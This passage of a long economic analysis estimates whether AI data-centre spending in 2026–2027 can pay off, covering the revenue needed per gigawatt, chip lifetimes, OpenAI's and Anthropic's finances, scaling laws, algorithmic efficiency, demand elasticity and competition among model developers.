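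With xAI and the smaller data-centre companies included, Wachter and Wachter put spending at $843 billion in 2026 and $1,223 billion in 2027, which raises the basic estimate to about 2.9 times. If half of the $155 billion spent in 2022 was for ordinary business, and that ordinary spending stayed constant, the jump in AI productivity would have to be about 4.4 times.

Managers may also invest less than their beliefs would justify, either to keep prices high or out of caution.

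Dario Amodei described a strong reason for caution in a February 2026 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast. Anthropic's revenue had been growing about tenfold a year and had reached roughly $10 billion a year. At that rate, it would reach $1 trillion by the end of 2027. But Anthropic has to order computing power a year or two ahead. If it ordered $1 trillion a year and revenue came to only $800 billion, or arrived a year late, it would go bankrupt. Amodei therefore planned for hundreds of billions of dollars, even though he found it hard to imagine that the industry's revenue wouldn't reach trillions before 2030.

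Someone in this position will turn down bets that are profitable on average, because too little computing power loses some sales while too much could destroy the company. The companies in Wachter and Wachter's model don't hold back for this reason. The five large spenders are much richer than Anthropic was and can survive bigger mistakes, but their margin for error is shrinking. Van Nieuwerburgh reports that their combined capex is projected to exceed their combined operating cash flow for the first time in 2026.

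Late spending and missing companies mean that managers must believe in a jump larger than 2.7 times. The true jump could still be smaller, because managers may be too optimistic or racing their competitors.

### What a gigawatt costs

To compare their scenarios with executives' forecasts, Wachter and Wachter convert dollars of capital into gigawatts of computing capacity at $12.5 billion per gigawatt. They use the midpoint of the $10–15 billion range Amodei gave in his interview, and contrast it with Van Nieuwerburgh's estimate of about $40 billion.

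The two figures measure different things. Amodei said that each gigawatt costs "on the order of $10-15 billion a year", while Van Nieuwerburgh estimates the cost of building one. Epoch AI puts the yearly cost of owning and running a one-gigawatt data centre at about $8.5 billion, or $13 billion, within Amodei's range, if the chips last only three years. Building one costs several times more. The Daily Star's *AI dreams crash into stark $7tn reality* cites estimates of $36 billion from Bernstein analysts and $60–80 billion from Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive.

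At Van Nieuwerburgh's more exact figure of $41 billion, the capital in each scenario buys less than a third of the capacity that Wachter and Wachter report.

| Further jumps by 2030 | Capacity at $12.5 billion per gigawatt | Capacity at $41 billion per gigawatt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 141 gigawatts | 43 gigawatts |
| One | 380 gigawatts | 116 gigawatts |
| Two | 1,020 gigawatts | 311 gigawatts |

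This changes how the scenarios compare with forecasts of capacity, but it doesn't affect the 2.7-fold jump, the output shares or the investment figures, which Wachter and Wachter calculate in dollars. Van Nieuwerburgh expects the United States to complete 183 gigawatts by 2032. On Wachter and Wachter's conversion, reaching that capacity would take less than one further jump. At $41 billion per gigawatt, it would cost $7.5 trillion, more than one further jump would justify.

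In early 2026, Elon Musk predicted that within five years companies would be launching a few hundred gigawatts of AI computing into space each year. If the equipment lasts four years, about 1,000 gigawatts would eventually be in operation. Wachter and Wachter match this capacity to their scenario with two further jumps. At $41 billion per gigawatt, 1,000 gigawatts would cost about $41 trillion, more than three times the capital in that scenario, though the cost in orbit could be very different from the cost on the ground.

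Amodei's own forecast is ambiguous. In the interview, he estimated that the industry was building 10–15 gigawatts in 2026 and that the figure would roughly triple each year, to perhaps 300 gigawatts in 2029. If 300 gigawatts is the total in operation by then, it would cost about $12 trillion to build, close to the capital in the scenario with two further jumps. If it is the amount added in 2029 alone, his forecast implies far more capital than that scenario.

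Some forecasts can be compared by output instead of gigawatts. Wachter and Wachter interpret Amodei's "country of geniuses" as adding $52 trillion a year to output, about 22 times what the AI sector would produce after the first jump. That would take roughly three further jumps, one more than in their most extreme scenario. In May 2026 Musk predicted that the economy would double in five or six years, whereas two further jumps would add 58% to it by 2030.

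Wachter and Wachter chose their two years of coin flips partly because many industry forecasts run to the early 2030s, so the overlap between the scenarios and some of these forecasts doesn't lend support to either. The executives who make those forecasts also decide on the spending or depend on it. Their optimism may explain the investment, but it isn't independent evidence that the investment will pay off.

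## Does AI revenue so far justify the spending?

OpenAI and Anthropic together took in about $27 billion in the third quarter of 2026, while the five largest American spenders are investing an average of about $200 billion a quarter that year. This gap doesn't show that the spending is a mistake, because data centres earn money for years after companies pay for them, and OpenAI and Anthropic are not their only users. A better test is to compare yearly revenue with the revenue needed to break even, including the return investors require.

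### What one gigawatt has to earn

A data centre with one gigawatt of computing capacity costs about $40 billion to build. Suppose investors require a return of 15% and the equipment loses 20% of its value each year:

capital cost = $40 billion × (0.15 + 0.20) = $14 billion a year

Electricity, staff and maintenance add only about $0.9 billion, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, for a total of $14.9 billion.

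The building cost per gigawatt depends on whether you count only the power for the servers or the power for the whole site. Epoch AI estimates $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, but closer to $30 billion per gigawatt of site power, because cooling and other overheads use some of the site's power. The same 35% charge comes to $15.4 billion a year per gigawatt of server power, or $10.5 billion per gigawatt of site power.

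Dylan Patel, founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis, told Dwarkesh in August 2026 that computing capacity costs $10–15 billion per gigawatt a year to rent (*Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028*). At $10 billion, the owner of our $40 billion data centre would have $1.1 billion left after running costs and depreciation, a return of about 3%. At $15 billion the return would be 15%, so rents at the top of the range are just enough to justify the spending.

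AI developers can earn much more from the capacity they rent. In an interview, Patel estimated that Anthropic's revenue has been as high as $50 billion a year per gigawatt. Patel sells research on the industry, so the estimate comes from an interested party. In the same interview, Patel relayed a belief that OpenAI could become profitable in the third quarter, but it lost more than $10 billion that quarter.

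Anthropic's accounts imply a lower average. The company spent about $9.9 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter, or 58% of its revenue, according to 财经网's *Anthropic第三季度营收170亿美元* (2026). Each dollar spent on computing therefore brought in $1.71. At a cost of $10–15 billion per gigawatt, that is $17–26 billion of revenue per gigawatt. The two figures are compatible if Patel's covers only the computing that serves customers and Anthropic uses half or more of its capacity for other things, such as training new models.

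### Why published estimates differ so much

David Cahn, a partner at the venture capital firm Sequoia, made the best-known early estimate in June 2024. Cahn doubled Nvidia's expected chip sales of about $150 billion a year to cover the other costs of data centres, then doubled the result so that the companies using the chips could earn a gross margin of 50%. This gave a total required revenue of $600 billion a year. Cahn put the shortfall at about $500 billion, although people often call the $600 billion figure the gap. The method does not specify a required return on investment or how long the equipment will last. Earning the same margin on the $640–795 billion that the five largest spenders are investing in 2026 would require revenue of $1.3–1.6 trillion.

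A November 2025 J.P. Morgan research report estimated that a 10% return on its modelled AI investments through 2030 would require $650 billion of revenue a year "into perpetuity", according to wording quoted by Tom's Hardware. J.P. Morgan expected those investments to total about $5 trillion. J.P. Morgan Asset Management cites the report for the same figure but describes it as the revenue needed on "current AI investments", which are much smaller.

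The $650 billion looks far too low as an annual revenue target. A 10% return on $5 trillion of investment would take up $500 billion a year, leaving $150 billion for electricity, staff and replacing worn-out equipment. If 70% of the money goes on equipment that lasts five years and the rest on buildings that last 15, depreciation alone would be $800 billion a year. The $650 billion makes more sense as income after deducting most of the cost of replacing equipment.

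The investment firm PIMCO instead based its revenue estimate on the number of users. In 2025 it calculated that $200 billion of servers could serve 4.9 billion people a month, assuming that a server costs $350,000, produces 2,000 tokens (word fragments) a second and is busy half the time. If each user brought in $20 a month, the industry would earn about $1.2 trillion a year. These assumptions imply that the average user receives about 10,000 tokens a day. Modest changes to them give anywhere from 2 billion to 8 billion users.

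The servers might earn PIMCO's $1.2 trillion if the industry found all those users, but they need to earn far less. If servers last five years and investors require a 15% return, $200 billion of them must bring in about $70 billion a year plus other costs, or little more than a dollar a month per user. PIMCO instead concluded that if the $1.2 trillion came entirely out of American wages, labour's share of income would have to fall by 4 percentage points, almost as much as it fell between 2000 and 2010.

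In September 2026, a Goldman Sachs team led by Ryan Hammond estimated that the five largest spenders would need about $300 billion of AI revenue a year to break even, as Al Bayan reports. A second Goldman team that month, under Eric Sheridan, arrived at $465–476 billion. As 赵 explains in *高盛测算：“AI第二阶段”的“资本缺口”要怎么补？*, the second estimate is how much the same five companies and SpaceX must earn in each year from 2028 to 2030 on the equipment covered by their $1.73 trillion of capex in 2026 and 2027.

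| Part of the required revenue | How Goldman Sachs gets it | Yearly amount |
|---|---|---|
| Profit before tax | 15% of $863 billion is $129.5 billion after tax | $164 billion |
| Depreciation of computing equipment | $1.21 trillion over five years | $242 billion |
| Depreciation of land and buildings | $518 billion over 15 years | $35 billion |
| Running costs | About 41 gigawatts at $0.836 billion each | $34 billion |
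| Total | | $475 billion |

Without any profit, the total would be about $310 billion. This is close to Hammond's $300 billion, so "break even" in that estimate probably means covering costs with no return for investors.

The 15% return is also less demanding than it sounds. Goldman Sachs applies it to one year's average spending, $863 billion, although the companies will have spent twice that, $1.73 trillion, by the end of 2027. Investors don't need 15% of the original price forever, because equipment loses value with age. But on Goldman Sachs's own depreciation schedule, the equipment would still be worth about $1.04 trillion in mid-2029, and the required profit would be about 12% of that. Requiring a 15% return on the full $1.73 trillion would raise the required revenue to about $640 billion.

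| Estimate | Spending covered | Required return | Equipment life | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequoia, $600 billion | One year of data-centre costs | None, but a 50% gross margin | None | Revenue of companies using the chips |
| J.P. Morgan, $650 billion | About $5 trillion through 2030 | 10% | Not stated | Described as revenue, but too low to replace equipment |
| PIMCO, $1.2 trillion | $200 billion of servers | None | None | Possible revenue from users |
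| Goldman Sachs (Hammond), $300 billion | Capex of five companies | Apparently none | Not stated | AI revenue of those companies |
| Goldman Sachs (Sheridan), $465–476 billion | $1.73 trillion in 2026–2027 | 15% of one year's average spending | Five years for computing, 15 for buildings | Revenue from the new equipment |

Sheridan's figure comes to about $11.6 billion per gigawatt, within Patel's range of rents. Morgan Stanley is more optimistic and assumes a gigawatt of rented chips brings in $22.9 billion a year. At that price, our $40 billion data centre would return 35%.

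### How long does a chip earn money?

Depreciation is the largest item in Goldman Sachs's calculation. If chips and other computing equipment last three years instead of five, depreciation on them rises from $242 billion to $403 billion a year. The extra $161 billion would wipe out almost all of the $164 billion profit.

The next table applies different chip lives to our one-gigawatt data centre, including $0.9 billion of running costs. The middle columns use the same formula as before. The last column shows the constant yearly income that would repay the investment with a 15% return, using the formula for a loan repaid in equal instalments:

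yearly payment = cost × *r* ÷ [1 − (1 + *r*)^(−*n*)]

Here *r* is the required return and *n* is the life in years.

| Chip life | Everything ages like the chips | $12 billion of buildings lasts 15 years | Constant income, buildings last 15 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three years | $20.2 billion | $17.0 billion | $15.2 billion |
| Five years | $14.9 billion | $13.3 billion | $11.3 billion |
| Six years | $13.6 billion | $12.4 billion | $10.4 billion |

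The last column is lower because the owner gets the same income every year. If rents fall as chips age, the early years have to bring in more. With a three-year life, even the most favourable calculation requires more than the top of Patel's range of rents. With a six-year life, rents near the bottom of the range would almost be enough. The assumed return also matters. Epoch AI gets only $7 billion a year with a seven-year life because it uses the average cost of capital in computer services, which is well below 15%.

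Sceptics think three years is a more realistic useful life for AI chips than the five or six in most companies' accounts, partly because Nvidia brings out new chips every year. Depreciating them over more years makes current profits look higher by moving costs into later years, but it doesn't change what the company paid. Whether the investment pays off depends on how long customers will rent the chips at a good price.

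A chip that still works may not be worth running. Patel says the newest chips do three to five times as much computing per watt as the previous generation. A data-centre owner may earn more by replacing old chips early if electricity is scarce, but old chips stay in use if chips are scarce. Van Nieuwerburgh compares lending against AI chips to aircraft leasing, but calls the comparison imperfect, partly because the value of chips depends more on how AI models develop.

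According to 张's *AI资本开支冲向1.7万亿美元，回报要达到什么水平才算合理？*, Amazon told investors that its servers and networking equipment break even after about three years and then generate cash for another two or three. On those figures, if the equipment lasted only three years, Amazon would recover its money but make no profit. Most of the equipment bought in the current boom is too new to show how long it will last.

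### What OpenAI and Anthropic earn

The two companies' revenues grew at almost the same rate in the third quarter, but their finances are very different.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, second quarter of 2026 | $6.7 billion | $11.6 billion |
| Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $10 billion | $17 billion |
| Adjusted operating result, third quarter | Loss of $10.9 billion | Profit of $2.5 billion |
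| Adjusted operating margin, third quarter | −109% | 15% |
| Latest annualized revenue | About $50 billion, late November | About $81 billion, 31 October |

The OpenAI results come from *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026). The adjusted loss grew from $10.1 billion in the second quarter to about $10.9 billion, a slower rise than revenue's. It excludes $2.6 billion of share-based pay, according to *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (金融界, 2026), so the loss including that pay is about $13.5 billion. Even with that pay excluded, revenue covered slightly less than half of OpenAI's operating costs.

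Annualized revenue is revenue from a recent period, often a month, scaled up to a full year. OpenAI's was about $50 billion at the end of September. Fortune, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported in December that it had hardly changed by the end of November, although OpenAI says it is growing rapidly. *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026) notes that in September OpenAI had given investors a figure $20 billion higher.

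Anthropic's lead over OpenAI is smaller than it appears in the table, because Anthropic counts the full value of sales made through its cloud partners, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some partner sales.

Anthropic's annualized revenue passed $47 billion in May (Anthropic, 2026) and $65 billion by the end of July, according to Reuters' *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (2026). It grew by about a quarter over the next three months. Ehsan (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion* that quarterly revenue rose 144% in the second quarter and 47% in the third, and that the company warns in its filing that growth may slow sharply.

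By standard accounting rules, Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company blames expensive short-term purchases of computing and $2 billion of charges for matching employees' donations. Short-term computing cost it $5 billion, about half of its computing bill. Anthropic expects to replace this with cheaper long-term capacity, but that capacity comes with $900.9 billion of commitments, far above the $518 billion that Global Rift counted. About $452 billion of those commitments fall before the end of 2030, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). That averages more than $100 billion a year, which Anthropic's current revenue would not cover.

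### Counting each dollar once

About $58 of every $100 that customers pay Anthropic goes on computing, so adding together the revenues of AI developers, cloud companies and chipmakers would count some of the same money more than once. Customers' spending shows whether the industry as a whole can support its costs, while the income of data-centre owners shows whether the data centres pay for themselves. Hammond's team says that the hyperscalers need $300 billion a year to break even, and that users must spend about $1 trillion a year on AI applications for the hyperscalers to earn strong returns. The second figure is higher partly because application makers and AI developers keep some of what users pay.

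The hyperscalers' AI revenue is difficult to separate from the rest of their cloud sales. Total public-cloud revenue was growing by more than 45% a year in the second quarter of 2026. AI developers' spending on computing gives a rough minimum for the AI portion. Anthropic's third-quarter computing bill is about $40 billion at an annual rate, and OpenAI has committed to spend about $50 billion in 2026, according to Epoch AI. Data-centre owners therefore receive about $90 billion a year from these two customers, though some of it goes to companies other than the hyperscalers.

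Epoch AI concludes that most AI computing probably doesn't go to the leading developers. Other businesses rent some of it, and companies such as Meta use their own chips to choose advertisements and recommend videos, then report any extra income as advertising revenue. Counting only OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue therefore understates what the data centres earn, but nobody outside the companies can say by how much.

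### Is it too early to judge?

Sceptics were making their case before the current spending. *The tension between exploding AI investment costs and slow productivity growth* (Martens 2024), published by the Brussels think tank Bruegel, projected from the growth in training costs that a single model would cost $60 billion to train in 2030. It calculated that advanced economies would need productivity growth of 3% a year to sustain such costs, and warned that investment might dry up. Businesses usually have to reorganize before a new technology makes them more productive, so the costs come well before the benefits.

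Two years later, AI revenue has grown enormously with little visible effect on productivity, so Martens's condition isn't a strict limit on what AI companies can earn. But Martens also expected the world's AI hardware costs to exceed $1 trillion only by the mid-2030s. Yearly capex will probably exceed that in 2027, so the revenue needed to justify the spending is much higher than Martens expected.

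More recent evidence on customers was also weak as of June 2026. Among companies reporting first-quarter results, 54% discussed AI and productivity, but only 2% quantified AI's effect on their earnings, according to 龙 in *AI弹药远远还没耗尽！高盛预计2027年科技巨头资本开支规模达1.4万亿美元*. Only 12.6% of people used AI every day, up about 2 percentage points in a year. Uber had spent its annual AI budget in one quarter, which suggests strong demand but also that customers may soon limit their spending.

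Price cuts also threaten revenue. They reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. So far this is small next to its $5.4 billion revenue increase, but OpenAI has cut prices aggressively too. J.P. Morgan's report compared the danger to the fibre-optic boom, in which "the revenue curve failed to materialize" fast enough to justify further investment.

Sheridan's team replies that low returns are normal early in a large build-out. Much of the money spent in 2026 pays for equipment that isn't earning anything yet, and the team assumes customers will use only 60% of the new capacity in 2028, rising to 85% in 2030. It also believes the hyperscalers' existing AI investments return more than 15%.

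We can partly test this by comparing current revenue with earlier spending. Goldman Sachs puts capex from 2023 to 2025 at $633 billion. At the ratio of revenue to spending it uses for 2026–2027, this equipment should earn about $174 billion a year. The $90 billion from OpenAI and Anthropic is about half of that, and they probably use less than half of the computing. Some of their payments are for equipment installed in 2026, so the comparison is too favourable. Even so, this gap is much smaller than the one between current revenue and current spending.

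Signed contracts are some evidence that revenue will justify the spending in later years. Amazon, Microsoft and Google had $1.69 trillion of unfilled cloud orders in mid-2026, up 152% in a year. Sheridan's team estimates that the three need about $1 trillion of revenue from 2028 to 2030, equal to 59% of those orders. But the orders include some business outside the cloud, and many come from a few AI developers that may need new investors to pay for them. OpenAI, for example, can pay for its orders only if it can cover its losses.

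Revenue also leaves out what users gain. Patel thinks users keep most of the benefit, and gives the trading firm Jane Street as an example of a customer that gains far more from AI than it pays.

### How fast revenue would have to grow

The table shows how quickly payments to data-centre owners would have to rise from $90 billion a year in the third quarter of 2026 to reach several targets by the third quarter of 2029. The last column assumes that other customers and the hyperscalers' own uses supply half the income. This is plausible because Patel expects OpenAI and Anthropic to take 40–50% of the computing added in 2027.

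| Target for 2029 | Income needed | Yearly growth if OpenAI and Anthropic pay for everything | Yearly growth if they pay for half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cover costs of 2026–2027 equipment, no return | $310 billion | 51% | 20% |
| Goldman Sachs's 15% return | $475 billion | 74% | 38% |
| 15% on the full $1.73 trillion | $640 billion | 92% | 52% |
| Goldman Sachs's 15% return, including equipment bought in 2028 | $850 billion | 112% | 68% |

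The last row matters because the companies plan to keep spending after 2027. Goldman Sachs expects them to spend an average of $1.38 trillion a year from 2028 to 2030, and each year's purchases would require another $380 billion of annual income.

The developers' own revenue has to grow at least as fast as these payments, and OpenAI's has to grow faster for the company to stop losing money. If OpenAI and Anthropic had to collect the whole $1 trillion a year that Hammond's team wants from users, their combined annualized revenue of $131 billion would need to almost double every year for three years.

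Their combined quarterly revenue grew more than fivefold in the year to September 2026, so all of these rates are well below their recent growth, but far above OpenAI's near-zero growth between September and November. The 2026–2027 spending could pay off even if growth slows sharply, provided that it doesn't slow as abruptly as OpenAI's seems to have and that chips keep generating revenue for about five years.

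## How well can the returns to further scaling be predicted?

Whether AI revenue can keep growing fast depends partly on what spending another trillion dollars on computing will achieve. Developers can predict fairly well that a larger training run will make a model better at predicting text. Profit is much harder to predict because several uncertain steps separate it from the money spent.

| Link in the chain | What we can measure | What we have to guess |
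|---|---|---|
| Money buys computing power | Prices and speeds of chips | Future chip prices |
| Computing power and better algorithms lower a model's prediction error | Error in past training runs | Future algorithms, and whether the trend holds for larger runs |
| Lower error brings new abilities | Test scores | Which abilities come next, and when |
| Abilities automate tasks | AI's effects in a few occupations | How much of a whole job AI can take over |
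| Automated tasks earn revenue | Sales so far | What customers will pay for work AI can't yet do |
| Suppliers keep part of the revenue as profit | Current prices and margins | How quickly rivals will catch up |

### From computing power to prediction error

Developers first train a language model to predict the next token in a huge collection of text and code, a stage called pretraining. They then use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for solving problems and giving useful answers.

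The usual measure of success in pretraining is the loss, or log-perplexity. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". We give the model the first three words and take the negative natural logarithm of the probability it assigns to "chocolate". The loss is the average of this number over many tokens. If a model always assigns the right token a probability of 50%, its loss is 0.69. Raising that probability to 60% lowers the loss to 0.51.

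A scaling law describes how the loss falls as training uses more computing power, C:

loss = E + a × C^(−0.05)

E is the error that no model can remove, because text is partly unpredictable. The rest is reducible error, and *a* sets its size. With an illustrative exponent of −0.05, ten times the compute multiplies the reducible error by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, a fall of 11%. Halving the reducible error takes about a million times the compute.

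Measured in dollars, this looks like a very poor investment. If a training run costs $1 billion, spending another $9 billion removes 11% of the reducible error. The next $90 billion removes another 10% of the original amount, and the $900 billion after that removes 9%.

### Why smaller gains can be worth more

Customers buy finished work, though, not lower prediction error, and the value of that work can rise faster as the error gets smaller. For example, a job might have 200 steps, and a mistake in any of them would ruin it.

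| Chance of a mistake per step | Chance of finishing the job |
|---|---|
| 2% | 2% |
| 1% | 13% |
| 0.5% | 37% |
| 0.25% | 61% |

Each improvement in the table removes half as many mistakes as the one before, but the first raises the success rate by 12 percentage points and the next two raise it by about 24 points each. A business might pay well for a system that succeeds 61% of the time but nothing for one that succeeds 13% of the time, because checking and redoing that system's work costs too much.

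The gains do shrink eventually, since no system can succeed more than 100% of the time. Many real jobs also allow mistakes to be corrected, which makes early systems more useful than the table implies. The larger problem for forecasters is that no formula converts prediction error into mistakes per step, so they can't predict from a scaling law alone when a job will become worth automating.

### What the 2026 evidence shows

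In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's record of pretraining loss, which covers 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code (Pachocki 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*). Pachocki acknowledges that publishing it gives competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position, but argues that the industry urgently needs shared safety measures.

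METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models, found in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times faster. At the new rate, the probability a model typically assigns to the right token rises by 17% a year, compared with 2% before. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that the speedup could be from four to ten times, depending on how METR fits the trend.

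This is good evidence that pretraining can still improve. It's weak evidence about the return on money, because OpenAI's chart shows dates but not computing power, which Raschka would like to see added. The formula above doesn't give a reliable estimate either, because its result depends heavily on the reducible error before the acceleration. Without better algorithms, a fall of 0.156 would take 30 times the compute if that error was 1.0, and about 1,800 times if it was 0.5.

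The acceleration may also be temporary. *gw's Shortform* (2026), on LessWrong, argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of research at once. If so, the steep fall in OpenAI's loss is partly delayed progress, and extending it into 2027 would be a mistake. Techkoll reports that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly. The difference is partly that Anthropic's loss had kept falling before 2026, while OpenAI's was fairly flat, which fits gw's explanation.

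Capabilities have improved even when loss has barely changed. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that OpenAI's loss changed little in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although the newer model was far more capable. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models with about the same loss, GPT-4o and o3, which have capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) notes that pretraining loss doesn't depend on that stage.

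Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* examines 19 open-weight reasoning models, which anyone can download and run. Among models with the same loss, scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests, rose by 6.9 points a year. That is 52% of the yearly progress of the best open models, with a plausible range of 35% to 75%, so about half of their progress came from something other than lower loss. The result may not carry over to the leading companies' closed models.

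The sharp fall in loss in 2026 did not produce a matching jump in capability scores. METR researchers suggest that models also differ in how well they use long outputs, such as written reasoning, so abilities can improve when loss doesn't, and loss can improve when abilities don't. Techkoll reports that they present this only as a possible explanation. The loss figures are also in doubt. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's test sample is small and that its newer models divide text into tokens differently. The choice of test data seems to matter less, since Ivanov got nearly the same result with web text as with code.

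The best scores on the capability index have risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points for models without reasoning, according to Epoch AI. This speedup may be a one-time change. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* finds that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024 and Anthropic's in late 2025. One explanation is that both companies got the same boost from reinforcement learning at different times. If so, the two doublings alone are not a reason to expect another.

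Progress also depends on what developers choose to train for. Epoch AI found an acceleration in three of four capability measures. The exception was based on a test that gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that recent reinforcement learning hasn't focused on. Forecasting revenue therefore requires judging whether developers are improving the skills that customers will pay for.

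### From abilities to useful work

METR's time horizon comes closer to measuring useful work. It is how long people take to do the tasks that a model can complete about half the time. Among models from 2024 and 2025, the horizon doubled about every 3.5 months, which is roughly tenfold growth a year, according to *METR Time Horizons*.

The growth trend in METR's time horizons is more reliable than the horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowing for errors in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in these times could make each horizon 2.3 times too long or too short. A business deciding whether AI can do a particular job needs to know the horizon as well as its growth rate. Measurement is also getting harder as models improve, as Kinniment, Shetty and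 colleagues (2026) warn in the title of METR's latest capability report.

Even a perfect forecast of AI abilities by date would not be enough to calculate the return on investment. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark et al., 2025) tests six ways of predicting what AI agents can do, some using compute and others release dates. Release dates can work well because spending grows and algorithms and data improve over time. But they don't separate these effects, so an investor can't use them to estimate how much worse AI would be with half the spending.

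The remaining steps in the chain depend mostly on guesses. AI test scores have risen quickly while official statistics show little effect on productivity, so forecasters have no stable past ratio between the two to extend.

### How much progress does money buy?

Better algorithms achieve the same result with less computing. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, a model that costs $100 million to train today would cost about $17 million in a year and less than $3 million in two.

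Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, says algorithms have driven most of the recent growth in capabilities. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training. At *GATE*'s starting hardware price, 10²⁶ operations take about $100 million of chips running for a year, an amount the five largest American spenders invest in just over an hour.

The rest of the spending is also necessary, because companies need chips to serve customers and try out new algorithms. Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Part of the return on a data centre therefore comes from the algorithms researchers discover with it, and nobody has published a good estimate of this part. *GATE* assumes that doubling research spending speeds up progress by 10%, but a much higher or lower figure would also fit the public evidence.

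Experiments with small models give a far lower estimate of efficiency gains. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (2026), Dwarkesh Patel and Jerry Han trained models with public methods and datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better model design made it 3.7 times as efficient. The combined gain was 44-fold over six years, or about 1.9-fold a year.

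Their largest runs used 10¹⁹ operations, ten million times fewer than 10²⁶, and they left out reinforcement learning and companies' secret methods. The size of the runs matters because some algorithms help large models much more than small ones. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) gives a hypothetical example of a design that raises the efficiency of a small training run by a factor of 1.1, and that of a run 100,000 times larger by a factor of 4. A company that discovers such a design and then scales up may credit the whole fourfold gain to the algorithm, although most of the gain appeared only because the company bought more computing power. Estimates that treat algorithms and spending as separate causes can therefore understate how much spending contributes.

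AI itself may change the pace of research. According to Lorica, OpenAI's chief scientist thinks AI could help produce a burst of new training algorithms as early as 2027. That would make computing for research more valuable, but we can't estimate from past data by how much.

### Does cheaper AI mean less spending?

When the price of AI work falls, total spending on it rises if the price elasticity of demand, ε, is above 1 and falls if ε is below 1. This elasticity measures how strongly the amount customers buy responds to the price. The threshold is also 1 for the elasticity of substitution.

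| Elasticity (ε) | AI work bought after a sixfold price fall | Total spending |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.4 times as much | 0.4 times as much |
| 1 | 6 times as much | Unchanged |
| 1.5 | 15 times as much | 2.4 times as much |
| 2 | 36 times as much | 6 times as much |

If the price falls entirely because of better algorithms, each piece of work takes a sixth as much computing, so the last column also gives the change in the total computing needed. A year of algorithmic progress would then leave more than half of the existing data centres idle if the elasticity is 0.5, while companies would want six times as many data centres if it is 2.

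Recent growth suggests that the elasticity is above one. OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined quarterly revenue grew more than fivefold in the year to September 2026, while the price of a given ability fell. The software developer Simon Willison took stories of companies surprised by their AI bills as a sign that OpenAI and Anthropic had found products customers badly want. But the models also improved, which would have raised sales even if prices had stayed the same, so revenue growth probably overstates the elasticity.

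The elasticity is also likely to change. A law firm that can check contracts for a tenth of the price may check every contract instead of a few. Further price cuts will then mostly reduce its bill, unless AI can by then do other work for the firm.

### How quickly do rivals catch up?

Several companies can sell almost equally good models. In mid-2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 on the capability index, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.7, according to Epoch AI. Each score is uncertain by about three points either way, so the scores don't show which model was better. Customers who see no difference will choose the cheaper one.

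Cheaper rivals are close behind the leaders. The Chinese developer Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026 with a score of 157.3, which the American leaders had passed between February and March. Moonshot therefore lagged by four to five months, give or take about two. If algorithms improve sixfold a year, a rival that waits five months needs less than half the computing that the leader used. It can also avoid approaches that the leader has shown don't work.

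Suppose a developer spends $1 billion on a model that earns $200 million a month until a rival matches it, and nothing afterwards. The developer breaks even if its lead lasts five months and loses $400 million if it lasts three. Real revenue falls more gradually, but the typical model version on OpenRouter lost half its market share within twelve weeks.

Open-weight models can push prices down further, because any cloud company can run them without paying for their development. Competition among these companies should bring the price close to the cost of computing. According to Ivanov, open models are improving by about 13 points a year on the capability index. This nearly matches the 14 points a year that Epoch AI reports for the best models overall, but Ivanov also cites a faster overall trend of 16.6 points a year, which would mean that open models are falling behind.

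Price competition hurts AI developers more than data-centre owners. Suppose a developer charges $100 for work that costs it $60 in computing, then cuts the price to $80 to match a rival. Its margin falls from $40 to $20, so it must sell twice as much to earn the same profit, which would require a price elasticity of demand of about 3. If sales do double, payments to data-centre owners also double. If sales rise by only half, the developer's profit falls by a quarter, but payments to data-centre owners still rise by 50%.

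Data-centre owners aren't fully protected, however. A developer that can't earn back its research costs may stop buying computing for research or fail to pay for capacity it has ordered.

### How the errors add up

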